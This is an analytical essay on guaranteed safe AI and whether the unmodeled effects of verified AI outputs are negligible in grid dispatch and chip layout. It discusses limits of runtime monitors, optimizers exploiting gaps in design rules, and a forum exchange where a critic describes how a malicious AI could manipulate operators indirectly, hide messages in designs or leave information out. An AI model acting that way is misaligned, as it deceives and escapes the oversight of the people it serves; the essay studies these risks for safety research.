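# Is the unmodeled influence of verified AI outputs negligible in narrow technical domains?

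## Verified AI outputs in grid control and chip layout

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for using powerful AI systems without having to trust them. An AI may find its answer by any method, but the answer can be used only after a separate program has checked a mathematical proof that it is safe. The proof refers to a model of the world, so it covers only the effects that the model includes. Researchers disagree about how much that limit matters in narrow technical work such as balancing an electricity grid or laying out a computer chip.

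Suppose an AI proposes a dispatch schedule for a power grid on a windy afternoon, setting how much each generator, battery and flexible load should produce or consume over the next few hours. The schedule charges the batteries now, holds a gas plant at a third of its capacity, and draws on the batteries when the wind drops at six. An attached proof shows that voltages, frequency and line loadings stay within their limits. The control room releases the schedule and the power stays on. But the schedule also earns the battery owners money, costs the gas plant's owner an evening's income, and gives the operators one more reason to stop double-checking. If a thousand schedules like this one contribute to the owner's decision to close the plant two winters later, the grid will have less reserve even though every proof was correct.

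Defenders of the approach hold that an AI output in grid control or chip layout acts only through well-understood equipment, so any effects missing from the verification model are too small to matter. Critics point to the operators, the market and the institutions around both domains. The two sides disagree about the size of the output's residual influence, which is roughly its effect on safety through paths the model does not cover.

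### The framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the approach, which has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's output changes the world. For a grid, it would contain the equations for power flow, each line's limit, how fast each generator can change its output, and a range of possible demand. The safety specification states which outcomes in that model are acceptable. David Dalrymple, who then directed a British research programme on the idea, gave two examples for grids in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (2025): voltage must never drop below a set level, and a set number of minutes of backup power must always remain. The verifier is the program that checks whether an output meets the specification in the world model.

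The verifier checks a certificate that accompanies the output, either a proof or a proved bound on the probability of harm. Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be just a few hundred lines of human-written code. People can therefore inspect the checker closely and leave the search for a proof to an AI that nobody understands.

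An appendix to the paper defines this formally. Let $S$ be the set of world states, $A$ the AI's possible actions and $O$ the observations it can receive. A world model is a function $m: S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$ that takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next sensor readings and the next state. For each policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) and world model $m$, a safety specification $\psi$ gives a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the grid stays within its limits. The verifier computes or estimates $\psi(\pi, m)$, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls in a permitted range.

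That expression has no term for the real grid, so the number's connection to the world depends entirely on $m$. This is why the informal version, Definition 3.1, adds a condition on the world model to those on the specification and the verifier. The specification must encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, and the verifier must give a quantitative guarantee relative to the world model. The world model must cover all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that bear on the specification, and where feasible err on the side of allowing too much.

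The specification determines how hard the third condition is to meet. If it covers only voltage, frequency and line loading over the next hour, the closure of a gas plant two winters later is not a relevant effect, and the model can ignore it. If it covers the chance of a blackout over the next decade, the model has to include the plant's owner. An engineer can therefore always meet the third condition by narrowing the specification. The first condition favors a broader specification, because Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have the public deliberate on the risk criteria, and people care more about blackouts than about line loadings.

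Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest using a nondeterministic model instead, which lists the things a person might do without assigning probabilities. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every one of them. A plant operator, for example, might follow an instruction, follow it ten minutes late, or ignore it. This approach seems workable for an operator with three options. It looks much harder for a market, where firms might do many different things and a schedule that is safe under all of them may be too expensive to run. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a single system to combine strong models of the engineering with weaker models of the social surroundings.

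Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the complaint that the world is too complex to model at all. They reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model merely makes explicit, and that a model can represent its own uncertainty. In their example, if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, then a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With five-minute steps and an $\epsilon$ of one in ten thousand, that bound is about 97% after a day but about 0.003% after a year, which is too low to be useful. Somebody also has to estimate $\epsilon$ separately from the proof, and an estimate of how often the line model fails will leave out the effect of the gas plant's owner unless somebody thought to include it.

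That arithmetic is one reason to keep the certificate horizon short, so that a certificate lapses and the verifier has to approve the next output. The other protection in the paper is a runtime monitor, which compares observations with the world model's predictions and switches to a simpler backup controller when they disagree. Dalrymple likewise says that the guarantee in the grid case lasts only as long as the surroundings match the model. But a monitor can only react to what its sensors measure, and grid sensors measure things like voltage.

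### One dispatch cycle

Many system operators repeat the dispatch cycle every five minutes. If a certified AI replaced the optimizer, one cycle would go roughly as follows.

1. **Forecast.** Software estimates demand and the output of wind and solar plants. The optimizer receives the numbers, and so do the people in the control room. System operators commonly publish their forecasts too, so traders read them.
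2. **Optimization.** The AI looks for a cheap schedule, given the prices at which generators have offered to run. At this stage only the verifier receives it.
3. **Check.** The verifier tests the schedule against the network model, including what would happen if any single line or generator failed. It then rejects the schedule or releases it.
4. **Instruction.** Each plant receives its target. Sometimes the recipient is an automatic controller. Sometimes it is a person in the plant's own control room, or an aggregator, a firm that manages thousands of home batteries and electric cars on their owners' behalf. People and firms can respond late, refuse, or report a fault.
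5. **Equipment response.** Turbines, batteries and inverters (the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid) change their output. These are the actuators, the equipment through which the schedule is meant to act. Their sensors report back to the control room and to the runtime monitor.
6. **Settlement.** Meter readings and prices turn into payments. The recipients are companies, and behind them traders, investors and regulators.

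Who receives the verifier's result at step 3 depends on the design. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for the British programme, Ammann distinguishes certified decision support, where a planning tool makes recommendations with checkable guarantees, from closed-loop systems, where a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller run the process themselves. With decision support, a person reads every output before it takes effect. A closed loop removes that reader but not the firms at steps 4 and 6.

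Engineers understand step 5 best, and a voltage certificate need not cover step 6. But the steps form a loop, because a firm's earnings at settlement affect the prices it offers the next day, which are the optimizer's input at step 2.

### One chip layout

Chip layout is slower than grid control and ends in a physical chip. It starts from the netlist, a list of the chip's logic gates and memory blocks and the connections between them, which software derives from the engineers' description of what the chip should do. The placement tool then gives every element a position. An AI doing this has many placements to choose from, since a large chip has billions of transistors, and its choice affects both speed and power use. The routing tool takes the placement and draws the wires through a stack of metal layers. Physical-design engineers also receive the placement. They look at where the wires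 are crowded and may move blocks by hand or ask the logic designers to change the netlist.

The layout then goes through sign-off checks. One program checks the widths and spacings of all the shapes against the rules of the foundry, the company that will manufacture the chip. Another reconstructs the circuit from the drawn shapes and compares it with the netlist. A third adds up the signal delays along each path, under pessimistic assumptions about temperature, voltage and manufacturing variation, to check that signals arrive on time. Engineers receive the reports and can waive violations they judge harmless. The design company then sends the file to the foundry, which serves as the actuator. The foundry makes the masks and, over the following months, prints the layout onto silicon. The first chips go to test engineers and the rest to customers.

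This fits the framework well. The foundry's rules and its models of transistors and wires serve as the world model, and the sign-off programs serve as the verifier. The big difference from the grid is that a dispatch certificate can expire after five minutes, whereas a layout certificate has to hold for as long as anyone uses the chip. A runtime monitor also cannot switch a finished chip to a backup layout.

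### The state of both fields in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder of speculative research, has backed the framework with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's founding document, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI-built safeguard that uses proof certificates to ensure another AI acts only within agreed specifications. The programme's modelling language was meant to describe all the causal pathways by which a task-specific AI might do harm, which made Definition 3.1's third condition a goal of the work. Real-time power dispatch was among the candidate applications. The document said an early demonstration should use a domain where scientists already understand the phenomenon in principle, small differences in starting conditions do not swamp the predictions, and an existing controller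 can serve as a baseline. These criteria fairly describe what people in this debate mean by a narrow technical domain.

ARIA (2024) then opened a call for applications, with £5.4 million for a first phase and £8.4 million planned for a second. Nine teams won places, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of them, SAGEflex, works on the edge of the British grid, where millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries will need coordinating. The team uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many devices learn by trial and error to make local decisions that fit together. Its objectives, listed on the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page, include a software platform that can run ARIA's gatekeeper workflow.

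The second phase did not go ahead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the machine-learning capabilities the programme had meant to fund would arrive without it. ARIA cancelled that strand and moved its £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped the planned second call for cyber-physical applications, though the first-phase projects, including SAGEflex, continue to their scheduled end. Nora Ammann took over as director, and the thesis she published in May 2026 made cybersecurity the initial focus. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million, and still names grid balancing as a possible domain for demonstrating the programme's methods.

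Ammann cites the pace of AI progress and the fading prospect of an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers as reasons for the change. None of the stated reasons is specific to grids, so the change is not evidence that certified dispatch fails or that its residual influence turned out to be large. The change did remove one likely route to trials on real equipment, which might have produced evidence either way. Ammann still lists energy-system dispatch and microelectronics as example applications, but the microelectronics examples are processor designs, memory systems and firmware, not chip layout. The programme ends in late 2027.

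*NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) reports savings at two American power companies of $20 million from dispatch optimization and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes how the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to help manage grid operations and support operators in real time. None of these systems appears to carry a certificate in the sense of Dalrymple and colleagues. Where operators have held back from using AI, missing assurance is part of the reason. The University of Oxford says the lack of safety guarantees has kept system operators and aggregators from adopting multi-agent reinforcement learning.

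Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found a related obstacle. Utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, but outputs that nobody can audit limit wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. A certificate would help with only part of this, because it would show that a schedule is safe in the model but not why the AI chose it over other safe schedules.

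Synopsys and Cadence, two of the largest sellers of chip design software, offer tools that use machine learning to search for better layouts, and Google has used its AlphaChip system to place blocks on its own processors. These layouts must still pass sign-off, so they face stricter mathematical checks than AI-made dispatch schedules seem to. However, the AI supplies no proof of its own. The checks establish that the foundry can make the chip and that it will run at the intended speed, but they include no specification of harm.

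## What residual influence is and when it is negligible

To argue about the size of an output's residual influence, people need a definition that makes it quantifiable, at least in principle. A causal graph provides one. It is a diagram with a node for each quantity and an arrow wherever one quantity directly affects another.

### The output, the equipment and everything else

Four nodes are enough for the windy-afternoon schedule:

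- $X$ is the output, the schedule that the verifier released.
- $M$ is the modeled actuators: what the generators, batteries and inverters do while the certificate lasts.
- $W$ is the omitted variables, such as the owners' earnings, the traders' bids and how closely the operators are watching.
- $Y$ is the harm. It equals 1 if a blackout happens within some agreed period and 0 if not.

The world model contains the path $X \to M \to Y$, in which the batteries charge according to the schedule and their power is available when the wind drops. The omitted paths go through $W$. Some start at the schedule ($X \to W \to Y$), as when an operator stops reading the schedules after finding nothing wrong in a hundred of them. Others start at the equipment ($X \to M \to W \to Y$), as with the closure of the gas plant.

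The definition compares the released schedule $x$ with a reference schedule $x^*$, for example the one the old optimizer would have produced. Write $M_x$ for what the equipment does under $x$, and $W_x$ for what happens to the omitted variables under $x$. The residual influence is then

$$R(x, x^*) = E[Y(M_{x^*}, W_x)] - E[Y(M_{x^*}, W_{x^*})]$$

where $E$ averages over everything else that varies, such as the weather. In words: keep the equipment doing what it would have done under the reference schedule, let people and firms react as if $x$ had run, and see how much the chance of harm changes.

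Residual influence is an example of what Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls a path-specific effect, the effect of a change that passes only along chosen arrows in a causal diagram while everything else stays at its reference value. In one of Pearl's examples, a firm wants to know what it would gain if a competitor believed the firm had made a certain decision, so it bluffs the competitor and secretly tells its own agents to ignore the decision. Residual influence is the effect of the same bluff on a grid, where everyone is shown schedule $x$ and paid as if it had run, but $x^*$ is run instead.

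$R$ can be negative. A schedule that pays battery owners well may lead them to build more batteries, which would make blackouts less likely.

$R$ also depends on the state in which the equipment is held. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. The drug therefore has no effect if aspirin is held at its untreated level of zero, but works if aspirin is held at a normal dose. Similarly, inattentive operators may do no harm while the grid has plenty of reserve but a lot of harm when reserve is thin. If the reference schedule keeps ample reserve, the formula gives a value near zero, even though the released schedule runs the grid closer to its limits. A cautious engineer would therefore compute the difference for every equipment state the certificate permits and take the largest.

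### Complete mediation

Complete mediation is the condition that every causal path from the output to the harm runs through the modeled actuators. In symbols,

$$Y(x, m) = Y(x', m) \quad \text{for all } x, x', m$$

so that once the equipment's behavior $m$ is settled, swapping one schedule for another changes nothing. Statisticians rely on the same condition in two well-known methods, and their experience with it is useful here.

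One is the front-door criterion, from Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*. Suppose a hidden gene makes people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get lung cancer. Comparing smokers with non-smokers will then give the wrong answer, but measuring the tar in people's lungs can rescue the estimate under three conditions. Every causal path from smoking to cancer must run through tar. Nothing hidden may affect both smoking and tar. And any hidden cause that links tar with cancer must do so by way of smoking. With smoking as $X$, tar as $M$ and cancer as $Y$, the effect of smoking is

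$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_{m} P(m \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(y \mid x', m)\, P(x')$$

where $do(x)$ means that somebody sets $X$ to $x$ instead of merely observing it. The outer sum tracks how smoking changes tar, and the inner sum how tar changes the risk of cancer. The requirement that tar carry the whole effect is complete mediation. The conditions about hidden causes matter to someone estimating an effect from records, but a verifier that works from the equations of power flow doesn't need them.

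The other method is instrumental variables. Suppose a health service writes to randomly chosen doctors urging them to vaccinate against flu, and researchers use the letters to estimate how much the vaccine reduces hospital visits. This works only if the letters affect hospital visits solely through vaccination, a condition economists call the exclusion restriction. It is the equation above, with the letter as $x$ and the vaccination as $m$. The condition fails if the letter also prompts doctors to tell their patients to stay at home. Choosing the doctors at random rules out hidden common causes, but it doesn't ensure that the exclusion restriction holds.

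Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, points out that the two methods share this restriction and expects it to be about equally controversial in both. It is hard to defend because it asserts that an effect is absent. Pearl's 1995 paper says that the substantive assumptions of a causal diagram lie in the arrows it leaves out. One of its diagrams shows how a soil fumigant affects a crop by killing eelworms, and it includes birds because they eat the worms. Imbens adds two arrows, since the fumigant might change what else the birds have to eat, and the birds might eat the crop. Neither arrow is far-fetched, so anyone who wants to leave them out has to explain why. Leaving out arrows that involve the gas plant's owner requires a similar explanation.

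Imbens thinks researchers in the physical sciences can sometimes rule out a link because nobody is acting deliberately. In social settings, he expects that effects that could exist usually do, and he quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman's remark that anything that could plausibly have an effect will not have an effect of exactly zero. The same distinction seems to apply to verified AI outputs. A turbine controller that receives only a target leaves little room for the output to affect the outcome in other ways, while a trader who reads a forecast leaves much more. Once people and firms receive an output, it is unrealistic to expect exact complete mediation, and the useful question is how large the remaining effect is.

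Even complete mediation would not guarantee that $R$ is zero. In the gas plant example, the schedule changes the plant's output, the output changes the owner's earnings, and the earnings lead to the closure. This path satisfies complete mediation because it runs entirely through a modeled actuator. It still counts as residual influence because the world model leaves out what happens after the plant produces its power. For $R$ to be zero, the schedule must act only through modeled equipment, and the model must also describe or cover everything the equipment's behavior causes.

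A linear model shows how omitting a path affects a prediction. Thoemmes and Kim (2023), in *Bias and Sensitivity Analyses for Linear Front-Door Models*, let $\alpha$ be the effect of the cause on the mediator, $\beta$ the effect of the mediator on the outcome, and $\gamma$ the effect that bypasses the mediator. The true total effect is $\alpha\beta + \gamma$. If the other assumptions hold, an analyst who assumes full mediation gets $\alpha\beta$ and is off by exactly $\gamma$. In their example $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.3 on a standardized scale, so the mediated effect is 0.09, and a bypass of 0.09 would double the total. They also find that $\gamma$ can offset other errors. A model can therefore match the record quite well and still lack a path. These results are for linear systems and may not carry over to others.

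### Three things that are not residual influence

Suppose the grid's frequency dips at half past six that evening. A storm has brought down a line, a battery is delivering 180 megawatts where the model assumes 200, and an operator at the gas plant has acted ten minutes late on an instruction. The only residual influence here is that the control room staff are slow to notice, because after months of correct schedules they have got out of the habit of looking.

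The storm is an outside disturbance because it would have come whatever the schedule was. The graph therefore has no arrow from $X$ to the storm, and the storm's direct effect cancels out of $R$. The schedule does affect how well the grid withstands the storm, but through reserves, which the model describes. An event is an outside disturbance only if its probability does not depend on the output. An attack by someone who reads the published schedule and strikes when reserves are lowest is therefore not an outside disturbance, though it may look like one.

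The battery's shortfall is a wrong parameter on a modeled path, meaning the model includes the causal link but has the wrong number for it. This error can cause a blackout as easily as anything else on the list, but a runtime monitor can detect it, and engineers can then correct the number. However, if earlier schedules wore the battery out by charging and discharging it too hard, and the model doesn't include wear, the shortfall is residual influence that looks like a bad parameter.

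The operator's lateness is a covered effect because the world model allowed for an instruction followed ten minutes late, and the proof held for that case. A sound overapproximation like this one allows at least every behavior the real system can show. In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal version, each real state corresponds to one or more simplified states, and every step the real system might take next must match one the simplified system might take next.

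A model can cover an effect without naming it. If the model allows demand to be anywhere within 800 megawatts of the forecast, it covers traders who shift demand by 500 megawatts, even though it doesn't include traders, but it doesn't cover a shift of 900 megawatts. An omitted variable drops out of $W$ if its whole effect fits within such margins, so wide margins are one of the main defenses of the negligibility claim.

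### How small errors add up

A policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality if the model is right at every step. At each step, the chance that the model is right, given that it was right at all earlier steps, is at least $1-\epsilon$. Multiplying these chances over $n$ steps gives the framework paper's bound, $(1-\epsilon)^n$.

With 288 five-minute dispatches a day and the earlier $\epsilon$ of 0.0001, the bound allows a daily chance of failure of $1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{288}$, or about 2.8%. Few grid operators would accept that. To keep this part of the risk below one in a million a day, $\epsilon$ has to satisfy

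$$1 - (1-\epsilon)^{288} \le 10^{-6}, \quad \text{so} \quad \epsilon \lesssim \frac{10^{-6}}{288} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{-9}$$

That is about 3.5 in a billion, or about one model error every 2,700 years, which is too rare to confirm by observing a grid.

The multiplication assumes that $\epsilon$ holds at each step regardless of what happened before. If $\epsilon$ is only an average over the day, we have to add the chances instead, which gives 2.88% rather than 2.84%, a difference that hardly matters at this scale.

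However, the 2.8% is a worst-case bound, not a forecast. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence in an Approximate Probabilistic Context*, prove a more general result that shows why. (Alessandro Abate later co-wrote the framework paper.) If the one-step behavior of two random systems matches to within $\epsilon$, the probabilities of any observable sequence of events over $k$ steps differ by at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^k$, which is never more than $k\epsilon$. They also construct a pair of systems that reaches this limit, in which one system has a chance $\epsilon$ at every step of falling into a bad state that the other can never enter. The equivalent on a grid would be a model whose every error causes a blackout.

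Real errors are mostly milder. If a model misjudges a line carrying 60% of its limit, the error has no consequences. If only one error in a thousand did harm, the daily chance of failure would be about 0.003%. Bian and Abate note that the bound is the best possible in general but can be far too high for a particular pair of systems. In their example, a weather model for a holiday resort, the bound allows an error of 0.003 in the chance of two rainy days in a row, while the actual error is about 0.0004.

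So the bound is pessimistic about the errors included in $\epsilon$, but it doesn't protect against errors that nobody counted. The general result shows what those might look like. In Bian and Abate's definition, $\epsilon$ limits how far the model's probabilities for the next step can be off, whether from a rare large mistake or a tiny push in the same direction at every step. Suppose each dispatch raises the chance that the gas plant closes by one in a hundred million. No monitor would detect that, but over the roughly 210,000 dispatches in two years, the chance could rise by about 0.2 percentage points. Frequent re-verification helps less here than with ordinary model errors. Each new certificate starts from fresh measurements of the grid, which corrects a drifting battery estimate but doesn't restore the plant owner's lost income.

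Anyone who claims that residual influence is negligible therefore has to specify the period and the number of outputs. The influence of almost any single dispatch will be negligible, but the combined influence of a year of dispatches across a whole grid may not be.

### Three standards of "negligible"

It also has to say negligible compared with what. Participants in this debate could have any of three comparisons in mind.

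If a certificate limits the chance of harm to $\delta$, residual influence is negligible when it is much smaller than $\delta$, because the true chance of harm is then close to the certified one. The reference schedule $x^*$ for this comparison should be neutral, meaning it leaves people and firms as they were.

One possible baseline, $x^*$, is what the replaced controller or person would have done. The old optimizer also paid plant owners, and human dispatchers also lulled their colleagues into complacency, so this standard counts only the increase in influence.

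Residual influence is negligible when its expected harm is small relative to the output's value. Ammann estimates the benefits of trustworthy AI in areas such as grid balancing at hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

These can lead to very different conclusions. In an invented example, a certificate limits the chance of a major blackout to one in a million a day, or about 0.037% a year. The new system's unmodeled paths add 0.1% a year, and the old optimizer's added 0.095%. A major blackout costs £5 billion, and the new system saves £200 million a year.

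| Standard | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate's bound | 0.1% against 0.037% | Fails: residual influence is nearly three times the certified risk |
| Replaced controller | An increase of 0.005 points on 0.095% | Passes: about a twentieth more than before |
| Benefit | An expected cost of £5 million against £200 million | Passes easily |

The benefit standard is very permissive here, because residual influence could reach 4% a year, or an average of one major blackout every 25 years, before its expected cost equaled the savings. That limit is more than a hundred times the certified risk. The savings may also go to people other than those who lose power.

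Other figures reverse the pattern. Suppose a looser certificate allows a 1% chance of a blackout each year, and the AI replaces an experienced human dispatcher whose unmodeled effects added only 0.01%. The same 0.1% is then a tenth of the certified bound, which looks tolerable, but ten times what the dispatcher added. A weaker certificate makes it easier to call everything else negligible, so the certificate standard works only if somebody has first checked that the bound itself is acceptable.

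The choice of reference also affects the two domains differently. Ammann suggests that specifications could limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. That reference is of little use for a grid, because a grid that nobody dispatches soon fails, and almost any schedule looks good by comparison. For a chip layout, doing nothing means the chip doesn't exist, so everything buyers do with the chip counts as an effect of the layout. The effect is much smaller when the AI's layout is compared with the one a human team would have drawn. The certificate standard can't currently be applied to chips, because sign-off puts no bound on harm.

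The certificate standard best fits the claim that verified outputs are safe, because "guaranteed safe" refers to the total chance of harm rather than the change since last year. A grid company deciding whether to retire its old optimizer can reasonably use the replacement standard, but it should keep the original baseline. If it instead compares each new system with the one before, and each has 5% more residual influence, every upgrade passes even though the total grows by more than 60% after ten of them.

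## The argument that narrow outputs act only through known actuators

Each of these standards needs a figure for residual influence, and nobody seems to have measured one for a verified output. Defenders instead give reasons to expect it to be small. They have not published those reasons as a single argument, but their papers and their replies to critics suggest one with five premises:

1. The certificate leaves the AI little free choice over the output, so the AI can't use the output to steer anything else.
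2. The equipment responds as the world model describes.
3. The people who handle the output add no important path from it to harm.
4. Markets add no important path.
5. Institutions, such as regulators and the companies that own power plants, add no important path within the certificate horizon.

This is a reconstruction, and defenders don't support every part of it equally. They assert the premise about equipment for electrical grids and semiconductors. They treat little free choice among outputs as a design goal, which a proof that only one output is correct would achieve. Dalrymple has proposed something close to the premise about people, but as a rule that advanced systems ought to follow. No prominent defender seems to have claimed that markets or institutions add nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues list the world economy, human users and sensitive ecosystems among the systems that people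 may be unable to model accurately by hand. Anyone who says that narrow outputs act only through known equipment therefore needs two premises that the framework's defenders have not argued for.

### Well-understood equipment

Defenders first restrict the approach to fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, where the result doesn't depend on what one particular person does. In their view, these include electrical grid control and supply chain management. They exclude chatbots because a conversation can go in any direction and nobody can formally specify what makes one safe.

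For chips, the argument relies on the foundry's design rules. Engineers model a chip in layers, with the logic gates resting on a physical layout and the layout resting on the physics of electric fields and solid materials. A designer who follows the rules can mostly ignore the lower layers and expect the circuit to behave as drawn. Because engineers design the chip so that they can check it, they don't have to prove anything about arbitrary arrangements of silicon.

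Engineering history gives this some support. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory has since brought the failure rate below 0.4% a decade.

Critics answer that design rules work because the designers want the bridge to stand. An engineer who wanted it to fall could probably satisfy every rule and still build in a fault by looking for places where the rules don't match the physics. An AI that searches hard for the cheapest design might find the same gaps without intending harm. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this hazard for safety specifications, noting that a stand-in measure can track harm well in ordinary conditions but stop tracking it once a system optimizes against the measure. Defenders reply that a proof, unlike any amount of testing, covers every design the rules permit, including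 the ones a saboteur would pick. That is a real advantage, but it depends on the rules being a sound description of the physics.

This is why defenders rely so heavily on sound overapproximation. A bound, such as a transformer's temperature staying below 50 degrees, can be true without being exact. It can also hold for a range of starting conditions, so engineers don't need to measure them completely. Defenders apply the same reasoning to biology. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, a checker could test each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This caution has drawbacks. The checker would also reject some useful gene therapies, and wider margins on a grid require more power plants on standby.

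Critics doubt that anyone can build a model of a complicated system that is both sound and useful. A model in which anything can happen is sound, but no schedule would pass a check against it. One of the defenders' own examples, a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation, shows the difficulty. The hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. Adding three springs to the simulation made it good enough for the robot to beat most people. But a certificate needs a proved limit on the model's error, and the springs came without one.

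### Monitors, backups and short horizons

Defenders rely on the runtime monitor to catch errors of this kind. If the ball bounced in a way the spring model didn't predict, the monitor would detect it and hand over to a backup controller. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the backup has to suit the setting. Switching off dispatch would be unsafe, as in their example of switching off the controller of a moving car.

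Pairing an advanced controller with a simple, conservative one reduces what the verifier has to prove. The verifier checks only that the conservative controller could still bring the system back to safety after the next couple of steps, so nobody has to prove that the advanced controller would be safe for a whole year. As soon as that check fails, the conservative controller takes over. A certificate that covers only a short period helps in a similar way, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI whose certificate lapses should shut down or move to a safe mode.

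The guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and the monitor tests whether it is. Using a monitor therefore doesn't contradict having a guarantee, although some critics argue that a real guarantee would make one unnecessary. Handing over to a conservative backup controller may restore the voltage, but it doesn't reopen a closed gas plant or bring back an operator's habit of checking. Monitors and backups therefore support the premise about equipment but do very little for the other premises.

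Dalrymple and colleagues seem aware of the wider problem. They say that using powerful AI will probably create unprecedented situations, so designers should assume that conditions will drift from those they planned for. They raise this as a weakness of testing, but if using the AI changes the conditions, the world model has to describe that change too. In a grid, part of the change would happen through people and firms.

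### Lists and averages

The framework represents people by a list of what they might do, so the proof doesn't cover anything left off the list. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a million miles of safe test driving may prove little about a self-driving car's safety if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. They are again criticizing testing, but a list of driver behaviors that engineers drew up before the cars arrived would have the same flaw.

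The list gets much harder to write when the AI is good at persuasion. One critic asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Someone suggested assuming that people are safe from any message below a certain number of bits, but nobody knows what that number is.

Defenders' other reason is averaging. They concede that the approach suits a problem less well when it depends on individuals whose actions don't average out, which implies that large crowds are easier. For electricity demand this is often true. Suppose each of $N$ households uses 1 kilowatt on average, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1 kilowatt, and that the demands of any two households have a correlation of $\rho$. The standard deviation of their total demand is

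$$\sigma \sqrt{N\,(1 + (N-1)\rho)}$$

If a million households behave independently ($\rho = 0$), their total demand averages 1,000 megawatts with a standard deviation of 1 megawatt. A correlation of 0.01 between households raises the standard deviation to about 100 megawatts.

A signal that reaches everyone, such as a price or an instruction to a million car chargers, tends to correlate people's responses. It can also shift the average response, however large the crowd. So averaging protects a model against people's individual quirks but not against their common reaction to an output. It offers no protection when the crowd is small, as with the few people in a control room or the single owner of the gas plant.

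Dalrymple and colleagues also make an argument that bears on people and markets. The loss-of-control scenarios that worry researchers most involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans. If the world is predictable enough for that, they reason, it is predictable enough for people to build adequate world models. The argument is more convincing for deliberate manipulation than for side effects. To exploit operators, an AI has to predict how they will react, but it can make them complacent without predicting anything.

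### Dalrymple and a critic on mental influence

The most direct exchange about people came in 2024, under the forum post announcing the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. A commenter asked what specification would let an AI radically change someone's ideas without driving them insane, and suspected that finding one would be about as hard as giving an AI human values in full. The commenter added that a very cautious specification wouldn't help, because the AI would either do nothing or keep the world on whatever path counted as least harmful.

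To avoid the problem, Dalrymple proposed that until someone knows how to give an AI human values, systems at roughly human level or above should have no mental influence on people except through achieving their agreed goals in the world. This rules out general-purpose chatbots at that level but allows robots that install solar panels without harming animals and talk to people only through a highly structured script. He conceded that the most likely failure was an AI that does nothing, but he thought people could specify some very valuable tasks without that result.

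The commenter replied that this amounts to telling people a malicious superintelligence can manipulate them only indirectly, which is not the assurance that "guaranteed safe" suggests. Even if designers stopped the AI from hiding messages in its designs, it could still manipulate people by leaving information out, and blocking one method gives no assurance about the others. The commenter also doubted that a system could be free to help, yet unable to do harm, in ways nobody had considered.

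The commenter's objection still has force when the AI has no malice. Dalrymple's rule is close to complete mediation applied to minds, and it has the same gap. It would block a persuasive message in a schedule, but it permits any influence that comes only from the system achieving its agreed goal. For example, it permits the effect on an operator who stops checking schedules because the power has stayed on for a hundred days. It also permits the effect on the gas plant's owner, who reacts to what the plant earned under a schedule that worked as intended.

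The rule is also hard to reconcile with some planned applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) aims for a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, using either autonomous control systems or AI decision-support tools. A decision-support tool works by changing what a person decides. It influences that person before any goal is achieved in the world, so a strict reading of the rule would forbid an AI at that level from advising a grid operator.

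Dalrymple also suggested in the thread that the AI's objectives stop at a fixed date, to guard against locking the world into a bad path. His post *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* likewise relies on people being able to change course periodically, as long as the specification keeps most of them physically and mentally intact. That condition means the specification must again cover people's minds, which was the commenter's original difficulty. The commenter also asked whether a fixed date gives up any assurance about what happens afterward. For a certificate it does, because a proof about the next five minutes doesn't cover anything later.

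Another defender in the same thread thought world models should leave out human behavior where possible, and cited cryptography and aircraft controllers as cases where guarantees are useful without a fully accurate model. Much of the appeal of narrow domains is the hope of getting similar guarantees there. But engineers can safely leave people out only if people's reactions to the output don't matter, which is the point in dispute.

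### Objections to the approach as a whole

A more general objection is that a rough model of the physical world can support an estimate but never a guarantee. Critics cite the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to rule out design bugs in the landing computer, but they proved nothing about the descent. The critics estimate that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

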